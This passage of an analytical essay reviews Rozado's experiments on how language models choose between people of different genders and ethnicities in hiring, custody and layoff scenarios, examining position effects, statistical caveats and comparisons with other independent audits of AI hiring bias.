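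When one candidate was better, the models' mistakes favored different groups at similar rates. When the two were equal, and an award or membership made their group explicit, the models wrongly picked white men 14% of the time and other candidates 24% of the time on average. This is consistent with the models using group labels mostly to break ties. The comparison is a little uneven, because for unequal pairs the researchers also counted declining to choose as a mistake in the weaker candidate's favor. The test covered only hiring decisions.

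If the files made the right choice clearer in some scenarios than in others, that would explain why file order had a weaker effect on bad outcomes. It would also explain why women had no detectable advantage in the medical scenarios, where the outcome was favorable but the answer was probably clear. Disputes between partners might then stand out because most of them have two plausible sides, although a stereotype about men in relationships would explain this equally well.

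#### Choosing and rejecting

A third explanation comes from psychology. In *Choosing versus rejecting*, Shafir (1993) argued that people give more weight to good points when they choose and to bad points when they reject. An option with both striking good points and striking bad points can therefore be the one people choose more often and reject more often. If models behave like this, and a woman's name brings favorable associations without removing unfavorable ones, it would help her win a promotion but do little to save her from a layoff.

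One of Shafir's problems, like one of Rozado's scenarios, was about child custody. One parent was average in every way, and the other had strong advantages and strong drawbacks. In the original sample, 64% of people asked whom to award custody chose the parent with extreme traits, but 55% of those asked whom to deny custody chose that parent too. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) put the problem to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model chose the extreme parent in 95.8% of runs when asked whom to award custody, and in 100% when asked whom to deny it. A model may therefore pick the same person whether it is asked who should win or who should lose.

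But the effect is disputed in people. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists two failed replications and one with mixed results. In the largest, with 7,901 participants, people were less likely both to award custody to the extreme parent and to deny it. Shafir and a coauthor replied in 2024 that the descriptions were out of date and that the finding returned when they updated them. One problem given to one old model is weak support for applying the idea to Rozado's twenty models, but it shows that the contrast between good and bad outcomes may have little to do with gender.

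### Data that would separate the explanations

Clearer files are the easiest of these explanations to check because Rozado's records already contain most of the necessary data. If one file in each unfavorable pair was strong enough to be picked 95% of the time, models should have picked the same file again in about nine pairs out of ten after the names were swapped. If they switched files in many more than one pair in ten, clearer files can't be the whole explanation.

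A better analysis would compare pairs that were equally closely matched. It should measure closeness independently of the decisions it is trying to explain, because a strong gender preference would itself make a model switch files. The ethnicity experiments could supply that measure if they used the same pairs of documents. If women's advantage in close contests for good outcomes were still much larger than men's disadvantage in close contests for bad ones, the difference would have to come from the decisions themselves.

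New runs could measure directly how close the choices are by letting models declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of résumé comparisons when allowed to. When they had to choose, the same kind of comparison produced what looked like severe discrimination. Rozado's files differ more in content, so ties should be rarer, but if many choices in his favorable scenarios were close, ties should be much more common there than in the unfavorable ones.

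The cleanest experiment would give models the same two employees' evaluations and ask some models which person to keep and others which person to lay off. With only two employees, these are the same decision, so models that keep the woman 56% of the time should also lay off the man 56% of the time. If they do, clearer files become the most likely reason for Rozado's near-parity on bad outcomes. If the layoffs are split evenly instead, the wording of the task must be responsible, and an employer could change who loses a job by asking whom to keep rather than whom to lay off.

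## Why did it matter who was listed first?

In the favorable gender experiment, the models picked the first-listed person in 57.2% of choices, even though the order of two files has nothing to do with who deserves a mortgage or a promotion. This advantage was slightly larger than the one women had over men (Cohen's h of 0.29 versus 0.26). Rozado found the effect in many of the twenty models, though not all, and found a similar one in the favorable ethnicity experiment. The effect was much weaker or absent when the outcome was bad.

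His text mistakenly says that the other 42.8% of choices went to "male candidates". They went to whichever candidate was listed second, man or woman, and men received 43.6% of all choices.

Every pair appeared once with the woman first and once with the man first, so the two averages are enough to work out how often each sex won from each place:

| | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 63.6% | 49.2% |
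| Man | 50.8% | 36.4% |

The models chose the woman nearly two times in three when she was listed first, but chose the man and the woman almost equally often when he was. Being listed first instead of second raised a man's chance of being chosen by about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the 13 points his file would have gained under a woman's name.

### The place or the file?

The label swap makes the gender result trustworthy, but it does less to support the result about listing order. In Rozado's op-ed example, the names switch places between the two showings while the op-eds stay in the same order. If the better op-ed is first, a model that judges writing well will pick it both times, which will look like a preference for the first position. Over many pairs, the better op-ed should come first about half the time, but this depends on chance.

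How far chance could have tilted the result depends on the number of different pairs. There were 50 in each of the 12 favorable scenarios, or 600 in all, if every model saw the same ones. Each pair would then account for 40 of the 24,000 decisions (20 models, two showings), and one strong file in first place could tilt all 40. Rozado's p-value, below 10⁻¹¹², takes no account of this. A cautious calculation assumes that all the models agree on the better file in every pair, which leaves only 600 independent coin flips:

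Standard error = 50 points ÷ √600 ≈ 2 points

Effect = 7.2 points ≈ 3.5 standard errors

Chance alone would produce a result this far from 50% less than once in 2,000 runs, so the position effect is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the printed p-value suggests. The true rate at which the first-listed candidate wins could be anywhere from about 53% to 61%. That range would be narrower if the models saw different pairs or often disagreed about which file was better. His earlier résumé study used other documents, and the first candidate won 63.5% of the time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

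The evidence for a difference between good and bad outcomes is weaker. Even if being listed first had no effect in the unfavorable scenarios, the gap between them and the favorable ones would be only about 2.5 conservatively estimated standard errors.

Showing each pair in both orders as well as under both sets of names would have avoided the problem, but it would have doubled the number of prompts. The existing records may still help. Fifty documents had to fill 100 places in each scenario, so some appeared in more than one pair. An analyst could check whether a document that came first in one pair and second in another did better when listed first.

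### Ties and overturned preferences

Researchers have known for years that the order of options can change a model's answers. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) documented this in GPT-4 and other models. For decisions about people, it matters more whether order only decides between equally good candidates or also makes a model pick the worse one.

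Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tried to separate the two. They used three small models, and had one of them, GPT-4o-mini, write résumés at four levels of quality for nurses, journalists, mechanical engineers and real estate agents. At each level they chose two résumés that were hard to tell apart. Every comparison ran in both orders, so neither place could have the better résumé more often. These are the shares of choices that went to the first résumé when both candidates had the same gender:

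| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models tended to choose the first of two excellent résumés and always chose the second of two weak ones. They mostly showed the same pattern when choosing a color for a child's room. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it learned in training, overrating options above the standard and underrating those below it. They are tentative about this, partly because it doesn't explain why models sometimes favor the middle of three options.

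Llama's four rates average 43%, which looks like a mild preference for second place, but at every level Llama strongly preferred either the first or the second position. Rozado's weak position effect for bad outcomes could also come from strong preferences that cancel out.

Yin and colleagues classify a model's preference between two options as robust, fragile or indifferent. With a robust preference, the model picks the same option in either order. With a fragile one, it prefers one option, but the order can reverse its choice. An indifferent model has no preference, so the order only breaks a tie.

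Suppose a model gives Mary's file 80 points and James's 77, then adds five points to whichever is listed first. Mary wins 85 to 77 when she is listed first, but James wins 82 to 80 when he is. If Mary's lead were ten points instead of three, she would win in either order.

A fragile preference is hard to tell from indifference, because in both cases the choice follows the order. To tell them apart, the researchers raised the temperature so that the answers varied more, and repeated each comparison 600 times, half in each order. An indifferent model should pick the two options equally often. In five of the 12 résumé comparisons and eight of the 12 color comparisons, one option won significantly more often. So at low temperature, the order must sometimes have made the models choose against their preference.

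This is good evidence that order does more than break ties, but the preferences it overturned were mostly slight, with splits such as 57 to 43. An option also counts as "worse" only because the model itself picked it less often. The method can't detect a preference when the effect of position is overwhelming. GPT-4o-mini always picked whichever of the two best résumés was listed first, even at the higher temperature, so the two tied at 50% regardless of any preference between them.

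*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes the more reassuring view that order effects are a way models have learned to express indifference when they are forced to choose. Averaging a model's answers over both orders, which counts "always the first" as a tie, gave better predictions of its other choices. Order effects were also rarer in larger models. These results are strong evidence that many order effects occur near a tie, but not that all of them do, because a slight preference that the order overturns would look almost the same in the average.

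A better test uses résumés that differ in quality. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs with known differences in qualifications, and had 15 experts in the relevant fields check the job criteria and the intended ranking. When models compared two résumés side by side, the order significantly changed which one they picked. If one candidate was better qualified and a model's choice changed with the order, the model must have picked the weaker candidate in one of the two orders, even if it rated the two as equal.

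### How much first place is worth in a close contest

Near-ties matter less in some uses of these models than in others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which studies models that grade text, argues that the comparisons responsible for most of the measured inconsistency are often the least important for getting the overall ranking right. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer ranking chatbots, but offers little reassurance to two closely matched finalists for one job, because the decision depends entirely on the comparison between them.

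*OSCAR* (2026), another paper on models as judges, offers a simple equation for how position and quality combine:

Chance that the first file wins = σ(γx + β)

x is how much better the first file is than the second, γ is how sensitive the judge is to quality, and β is the effect of being listed first. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%. If the files are equally good, x is zero and the probability depends only on β.

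If all of Rozado's favorable pairs had been exact ties, a β of about 0.29 would produce his 57.2%. The more uneven the pairs, the larger β has to be to produce the same average:

| How often the better file would win without a position effect | How often first place would win an exact tie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 95% | 78% |

If the position effect is real and some of the pairs weren't ties, his average understates how much being listed first helps when two people are well matched.

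The effect could be weak in the unfavorable scenarios because the files made the choice clearer. According to the equation, if the first-listed file wins 57.2% of ties, it would win only 51.4% of decisions in which one of the two files would otherwise win 95% of the time.

Ignoring position also makes a judge look less able to tell good from bad. In one comparison of 20 judges in *OSCAR*, the model Mixtral-8x7B ranked as the second least sensitive to quality. It moved up to 15th when the analysis accounted for position.

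### Position compared with gender

Yin and colleagues also had each model choose between a man and a woman 1,024 times. GPT-4o-mini picked the woman 54.8% of the time, close to Rozado's figure, but it picked whoever was in the favored place 92.8% of the time. The favored place was first or second, whichever had won more often between candidates of the same gender. Claude 3 Haiku picked the candidate in the favored place 84.3% of the time, and Llama 3 8B did so 72.3% of the time. Nearly all the candidates who won from the other place were women.

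These effects are far larger than Rozado's. Yin and colleagues measure h from 50%, and on that scale GPT-4o-mini's position effect is about 1.0, while Rozado's is 0.14. Yin and colleagues deliberately chose résumés that were hard to separate and tested small models that had to answer with a name and no explanation, which makes the difference less surprising. Rozado's finding that position and gender mattered about equally is probably a better guide to the larger models of 2025. It also fits an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) of decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, which Roy and colleagues cite for its finding that ties and order preferences rival the demographic effects under study.

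Yin and colleagues suspect that position matters more than gender in some models because developers have worked to reduce social biases such as gender bias and have largely overlooked position. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Newer models

Order effects seem to be shrinking in newer models, but unevenly. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varied the order of the possible verdicts in a question. On average, models chose a verdict only 2.1 percentage points more often when it was listed first, and in 83% of cases a model gave the same verdict all 33 times, across both orders. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which in a later test favored the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in an open answer, and the last option by 23.3 points when the question was yes or no. An employer who rewords a prompt could therefore reverse which candidate benefits from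 the order.

The effects of wording and order can also look like a moral view. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) examines moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers and attributes the apparent shifts in judgment to how the question is asked. It recommends asking each question in every combination of order and wording before deciding what a model values.

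An apparent preference for the first position may also be a preference for its label. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, L3TR, that did especially well when the right résumé was at the top of the list, mainly because it favored the identifier "A", which the first résumé carried. Rozado's test has the same ambiguity. The header of the first op-ed is always "Op-ed 1", so his models may have favored the number as much as the position.

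Order can matter inside a single file as well. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked how likely it was that the defendant was guilty, on a scale from 1 to 10. The evidence stayed the same, but the incriminating part came either before or after the exonerating part. These are the average ratings when the judge gave only one rating, at the end:

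| Judge | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 |

The people, who included Polish judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys, gave more weight to what they read last, as the models did. GPT-5.2 was the least affected by order of the three. This remained true when the judge also had to give a rating halfway through, although GPT-5.2's order effect then grew to 0.6 points. Instructions did not reliably remove the effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its order effect by about a third of a point, which left most of it in place.

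Bessis and colleagues point out that this differs from a preference for the first of two people, because it concerns how a model combines evidence about one person. But both could affect the same decision. In Rozado's sentencing scenario, for instance, the decision could depend on which accomplice comes first and on whether each one's file ends with the crime or with the mitigating circumstances.

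### When the list is not random

Rozado's design put men and women first equally often, but real lists usually have an order, such as alphabetical or by date. If a model has Rozado's position effect and no preference for any group, a group's share of the wins against everyone else will be:

42.8% + 14.4% × (share of those pairs in which the group comes first)

If people are listed alphabetically, someone named Garcia always comes before someone named Johnson or Williams, and so wins 57.2% of otherwise equal contests with them. Most groups have surnames throughout the alphabet, so the effect on a whole group would usually be small. For example, a group listed first in 60% of its pairs would win 51.4% of them.

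Listing applicants in the order they applied can do more harm. Suppose a company tells a mostly male department about a promotion a week before it tells everyone else. If men are then listed first in 80% of the pairs of a man and a woman, they will win 54.3% of those comparisons. They would win 80% if the model always chose the first of two close candidates, as GPT-4o-mini did with the best résumés.

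Some forms always list people in the same order. If a custody file always puts the mother's report before the father's, the mother gets the advantage of being first in every case. Combined with the preference for women that Rozado measured, that advantage would let her win 63.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% if the form put the father first.

Swapping the names would not reveal this kind of problem. The company with the promotion could rerun every pair with the men's and women's names exchanged, find that the model treats them identically, and still promote more men until somebody shuffled the list.

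## Do other studies find the same preferences?

Several independent teams have found that language models favor women, though usually by less than in Rozado's experiments. Others have found that the preference depends on the job and can reverse in jobs done mostly by men. The newest models in these studies show little preference when they score candidates one at a time. Findings on ethnicity are much less consistent.

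### Rozado's hiring study

The closest comparison is with Rozado's own earlier work. In the hiring study, which the journal PeerJ Computer Science published in 2026, Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same occupation, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He covered 70 occupations, with ten job descriptions for each, and showed every pair twice with the names swapped. That made 30,800 decisions, of which 30,690 were valid. He also tried five variations:

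| What the models saw | Result |
|---|---|
| A man's name and a woman's name | Women picked 56.9% of the time |
| The same, plus a line stating gender | Women picked 58.9% of the time |
| "Candidate A" for every man, "Candidate B" for every woman | A picked 52.3% of the time |
| The same letters, alternating between the sexes | Men and women picked equally often |
| One CV at a time, to score from 1 to 10 | Women scored slightly higher (0.09 standard deviations) |
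| Pronouns after one of the two names | Candidate with pronouns picked 53.0% of the time |

All 22 models significantly favored women when names were included. They also favored women in all 70 occupations, although the gap for carpenters was small enough to be chance. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither did "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

The Manhattan Institute experiments gave smaller figures, 54.1% with names alone and 56.4% with the gender line. Rozado used newer models and different decisions in those experiments, and either could explain the drop. The gender line added about two points in both studies. This is a useful replication with new documents, but Rozado ran both studies with the same method, so any fault in the method would probably affect both.

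Both men and women did better with pronouns after their names ("he/him" for a man) than without them, so models evidently respond to small additions that have nothing to do with which sex they prefer. The order of the CVs had the largest effect. The first candidate won 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favored first place. The exception, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, favored second place.

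When the models scored one CV at a time, the preference for women nearly vanished, and no single model showed a significant gap. That fits Rozado's case for side-by-side choices, but part of the contrast may come from rounding. Women led by 0.09 standard deviations, which, judging by his test statistic, refers to the spread in how much a CV's score changed between its two names. If scores were fine enough to rule out ties, a lead of that size would put the woman's copy of a CV ahead about 54% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 10, many copies will tie, but a model choosing between them has to pick one.

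The models picked women more often for occupations that already employ more women. The correlation was 0.48, so the female share of an occupation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how often the models picked women (0.48² = 23%). The true correlation may be higher, because each occupation's figure rests on only about 440 decisions and chance alone can move it by nearly five points. The models therefore seem to have both a general preference for women and a stereotype about who does which job.

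### Audits that score people one at a time

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups, by changing the name, the pronouns and other clues. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral summarized each application and rated the candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

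The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though Mistral's models did so to a lesser degree. To check that the changes worked, the researchers asked the models for each candidate's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Rozado reports no such check, which adds to the doubt about how well his names conveyed ethnicity.

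Gaebler and colleagues then repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded prompts, with résumés only, and with the job moved to a mostly white district in West Virginia, and found the same pattern each time. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a later summary of the project by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, says that the project tested 11 models and that the gaps were often just a few percentage points.

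This study is the best independent support for Rozado's gender result, because the applications were real and the researchers changed only the signs of race and sex. But it covers only teaching, and two-thirds of the applicants were women, so it can't show whether models favor women in general or only as teachers.

The economist Jiafu An and three coauthors covered a wider range of jobs. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés, giving each one education, experience and skills at random, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. They describe the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores compared with those of white men:

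| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Men | 0 | −0.30 |

Averaged over men and women, Black candidates are only 0.07 points behind white candidates, because the bonus for Black women offsets about half of the penalty for Black men. Rozado reports his ethnic results without splitting them by sex, so his very small differences could hide larger ones in opposite directions for men and women. Anyone with his records could check this, since most first names show the candidate's sex.

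Even a third of a point on a 100-point scale matters near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, as about 35% of the applicants did, An and the coauthors estimate that Black women's chance of advancing would rise by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, while Black men's would fall by 1.4. These effects are far smaller than the 13-point difference that a woman's name made to a file in Rozado's pairs.

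### Jobs that mostly men do

An and the coauthors found women ahead in male-dominated and female-dominated jobs alike. Two other teams did not.

*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), by Rochana Chaturvedi and Sugat Chaturvedi, used 332,044 real job ads. For each ad, a model had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for an interview. Most of the models favored men, especially for better-paid jobs, and they recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations. Claburn (2025) reports in *Open source AI hiring bots favor men* that the ads came from an Indian job portal and that the six models were fairly small and free for anyone to download. The share of recommendations going to women ranged from 1.4% with Ministral to 87.3% with Gemma.

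The researchers also adjusted each model so that it recommended men and women equally often overall, and then compared the pay in the ads. Ministral recommended women for jobs that paid less than half as much as the men's. The gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and Granite, while Llama 3 recommended women for better-paid jobs than it did men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found a much smaller pay gap, under three cents on the dollar across all industries. Its figure of 89 cents on the dollar came from the worst combination of model, industry and prompt.

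Shares as extreme as 1.4% and 87.3% make sense because the models had no CVs to read. The two candidates differed only in sex, so a stereotype about the job could decide the choice. Rozado's models had two full CVs to compare as well as the candidates' sex.

A study published in PNAS in November 2026 found job stereotypes even with résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the researchers assigned the applicants' gender at random. When models screened the applicants, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

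Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), puts the difference at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 points lower. He argues that earlier studies contradicted one another because the two effects cancel out in an average. If so, a study's result would depend on its mix of jobs.

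That can't be the whole story, because women led in every one of Rozado's 70 occupations, including the male-dominated ones. The studies fit together better if you look separately at a model's general preference and at its stereotypes about jobs:

| Study | General preference | Effect of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado's hiring study | Women, in all 22 models | Women did better where more women work |
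| VoxDev | Women, in all five models | Women led in both kinds of job |
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Men, in most of six models | Women did better where more women work |
| PNAS study | Close to none on average | Women did better where more women work |

Three of the four studies found the stereotype. The general preference varies much more. The choice of model is clearly one reason, since Ministral and Gemma differed widely on the same ads.

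### The 2024 text-matching study

The starkest result against women and Black candidates comes from a 2024 study at the University of Washington. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe how they tested embedding models, which don't answer questions. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software can then rank résumés by how well they match a job description:

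Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here, a is the list for the job description and b is the list for the résumé. The result is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction.

Wilson and Caliskan put 80 names on each of 554 résumés and used three embedding models to match them with 571 job descriptions. They took the best-matching 10% for each job and tested whether any group was overrepresented. White names were favored in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were favored in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names were never favored in direct comparisons with white men's.

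These percentages are the share of tests in which one group did better. They don't show how much better it did, so 85.1% shouldn't be compared with Rozado's 56.4%. The white names were also about 5.5 times as common as the Black ones in a large collection of text, because the researchers wanted to mirror the American population, so the models may have reacted partly to how familiar a name was. Familiarity can't easily explain the gender result, since the men's and women's names within each race were about equally common.

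Audits of models that do answer questions have since mostly found the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had 14 models decide whether to call back candidates for real entry-level jobs. The only one from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names or men. Nine of them favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and ten of the 12 that took the gender test favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

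The 2024 result could still hold for text matching, which employers can use to narrow down applications before a person or chatbot reads them. Tests of chat models are poor evidence about that step. But a difference between groups in a text-matching ranking may also partly reflect the ranking's instability. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* cites 2025 research in which changing the name, or just the formatting, could move candidates by comparable amounts.

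### One model, three answers

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* presents its results as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the older generation consists of one model, and other teams got different answers from GPT-3.5:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Sex it favored | Ethnic groups it favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real applications for teaching jobs | Women | Black, Hispanic and Asian |
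| VoxDev | Score fictitious résumés for many jobs | Women | White among men, Black among women |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Say yes or no to a callback for entry-level jobs | Men | White |

In all three studies the model judged one person at a time, so the difference between choosing and scoring can't explain the disagreement. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times under the same name, and the teams may have used different versions. Gaebler and colleagues also had the model write a summary before it gave a rating, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* allowed only a one-word answer. But women still got higher ratings when Gaebler and colleagues dropped the summary. The other possible causes are the jobs, the names and how much the model had to read about each person, and no study has varied these one at a time.

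Prompt wording is another possible reason for conflicting results. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) varied how obvious it was that a prompt was testing for gender bias, and the model's choices about gender changed. They also compared two ways to measure a preference, using either the answer a model gives or the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Counting answers tended to make the bias look larger. This can happen because a model that gives "the woman" a probability of 52% and always returns its most likely answer will pick the woman every time.

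Rozado counted answers, but at most settings his models chose their words with some randomness, which reduces the effect. It is harder to tell whether his models recognized the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to say in their own words what a prompt was for. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality, and to zero for single applications. Rozado's two files always differed, which should have helped hide his purpose. The line with "male" or "female" may have revealed it, which would be a reason to trust the runs without that line more.

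Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether the form of the question can reverse a bias. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models had favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and didn't find it. But they let the models declare ties, and they suggest that forcing models to choose, as Rozado also did, may have caused part of the original reversal.

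Two rewordings of their prompts did seem to bias the models against Black candidates, by about a third of a standard deviation. But in those runs, the Black names had happened to appear on weaker applications, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings. So wording can matter, as Gao and Kreiss found, but some apparent effects of wording come from mistakes in how researchers pair names with applications. Rozado's label swap prevents that mistake.

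### Compared with people

Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University collected more than 43,000 simulated decisions from models and compared them with the answers of about 1,000 people. The tasks included lending money to the owner of a small business, trusting a babysitter and rating a boss. According to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), models and people both favored those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. But age and religion also affected the models' decisions about money, which often favored older people. Gender mattered only in certain models and scenarios.

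The university's summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so they are hard to compare with Rozado's. But they suggest he may have left out labels that matter as much as the ones he tested. A model that is nearly neutral between ethnic groups could still treat a loan applicant differently because of age or religion.

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago found that models can also form new biases as they work. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, models filled 40 positions, choosing for each among candidates from four invented ethnic groups. They then learned how each hire had turned out, which was random. If a doctor from one group did badly, for example, a model would avoid hiring doctors from that group and make its members janitors instead. The models scored 65% higher than people on a measure of how strongly each group ended up in one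 kind of job. Newer, more capable models did this more than older ones.

The groups were invented, so the models can't have learned stereotypes about them in training. The models formed stereotypes from a few chance results. Rozado's experiments could not have detected this because he started a new conversation for every decision. An employer's system might well keep a record of earlier hires, and a model that looked neutral in his test could become biased in such a system.

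The third comparison involved real applicants but no chatbot. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs. The tool runs each transcript through a model built on RoBERTa, an older language model that extracts features from text and doesn't write replies. A second program, based on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts, turns those features into a score. The tool isn't given the applicant's sex.

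On average, the tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men. The recruiters scored men 0.11 standard deviations above women, a gap that could be due to chance. Men were 59% of the applicants, but they made up 48% of the tool's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters' top quarter.

Since the researchers didn't swap names on identical interviews, the women may have given better answers. The tool's scores predicted who would have a new job or role a year later much better than the recruiters' scores did, so they contained some useful information. The recruiters also saw or heard the applicants, while the tool had only the words. The study is therefore good evidence that replacing recruiters with this tool would put more women on the shortlist, but poor evidence that the tool is biased toward women. A general-purpose model in the same role might behave quite differently from this tool,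 as it might from the hiring software in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

### Models from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is the most careful test of recent models. It covers Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. In 40,726 requests, these models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. Only the applicants' names indicated race or gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference by race or gender after correction for the number of tests.

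To find out how small a bias they could detect, they planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. They reliably recovered a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, but not one of a tenth. The hiring ratings were more precise, enough to detect a racial gap of about 0.05. The clearest effect they measured came from the order of the list. The first candidate gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, at least as much as any group gained or lost. Order also mattered about as much as gender in Rozado's favorable scenarios, and more than gender in his hiring study.

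Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on résumés for Indian jobs and found little or no effect of names that suggest race or caste. Some individual scores still differed widely. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Such differences went in both directions and largely canceled out in the averages, but they could still affect an individual applicant. All four models also picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, so the first-place advantage in Rozado's data isn't universal.

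The two OpenAI models in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* are the most recent in any of these studies. They scored CVs from 0 to 100. GPT-6 Luna gave women 0.33 points more than men when the CV stated the candidate's gender, and 0.23 more when only the name suggested it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gaps were 0.02 and 0.26. None of these gaps was significant, but the largest is not much below the 0.45 points by which GPT-3.5 Turbo favored women in An and coauthors' résumé experiment, which used several hundred times as many résumés. GPT-6 Luna's score for an unchanged CV varies by about four points from run to run, so with 572 CVs, the study could easily have missed a real gap of half a point.

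*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* offers better evidence of change, since every model had the same task. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender, while most of the other models released since 2024 favored women. One model doesn't establish a trend, though, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed no gender gap.

None of these tests forced a 2026 model to choose between a man and a woman with different files. The 22 models in Rozado's hiring study also looked almost neutral when they scored CVs one at a time, but all of them favored women when they had to choose. The small gaps in the newest models may mean that the preference has faded, or only that scoring rarely reveals it.

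## Where could the preference for women come from?

Most of the preference seems to develop while developers are turning a text predictor into an assistant, but it is unclear what in that training causes it. Rozado suggests five possible sources:

| Source | How it could lead a model to favor women |
|---|---|
| Text used in pretraining | Much of it comes from elite media, universities and Wikipedia. If it often calls for correcting social disadvantages, a model may learn to link some groups with favorable judgments. |
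| Fine-tuning | The people who write or rate sample answers pass on their own values, or what they think the developer wants. |
| Generalization | A link between a group and a good quality in one subject carries over to other subjects. |
| Text from earlier models | A new model learns from an older one's answers, including its biases, and each round can strengthen them. |
| System prompts | A developer's hidden instructions, which come before the user's message, contain assumptions about fairness. |

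Rozado ran no experiment to separate the possible causes, and he calls the question open in his hiring study. Several causes could also work together. For example, developers are unlikely to have trained a model to choose between two mortgage applicants, so anything it learned in fine-tuning would have to generalize to affect that choice.

Hidden instructions are the easiest source to rule out. Rozado reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces and supplied his own system prompts, so he avoided the ones that developers put at the start of each conversation in chatbots such as ChatGPT. His prompt for the op-eds didn't mention fairness. A developer could still add text behind the interface, but the hiring study also included small models that anyone can download, such as Mistral 7B, and they favored women too.

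### Before and after fine-tuning

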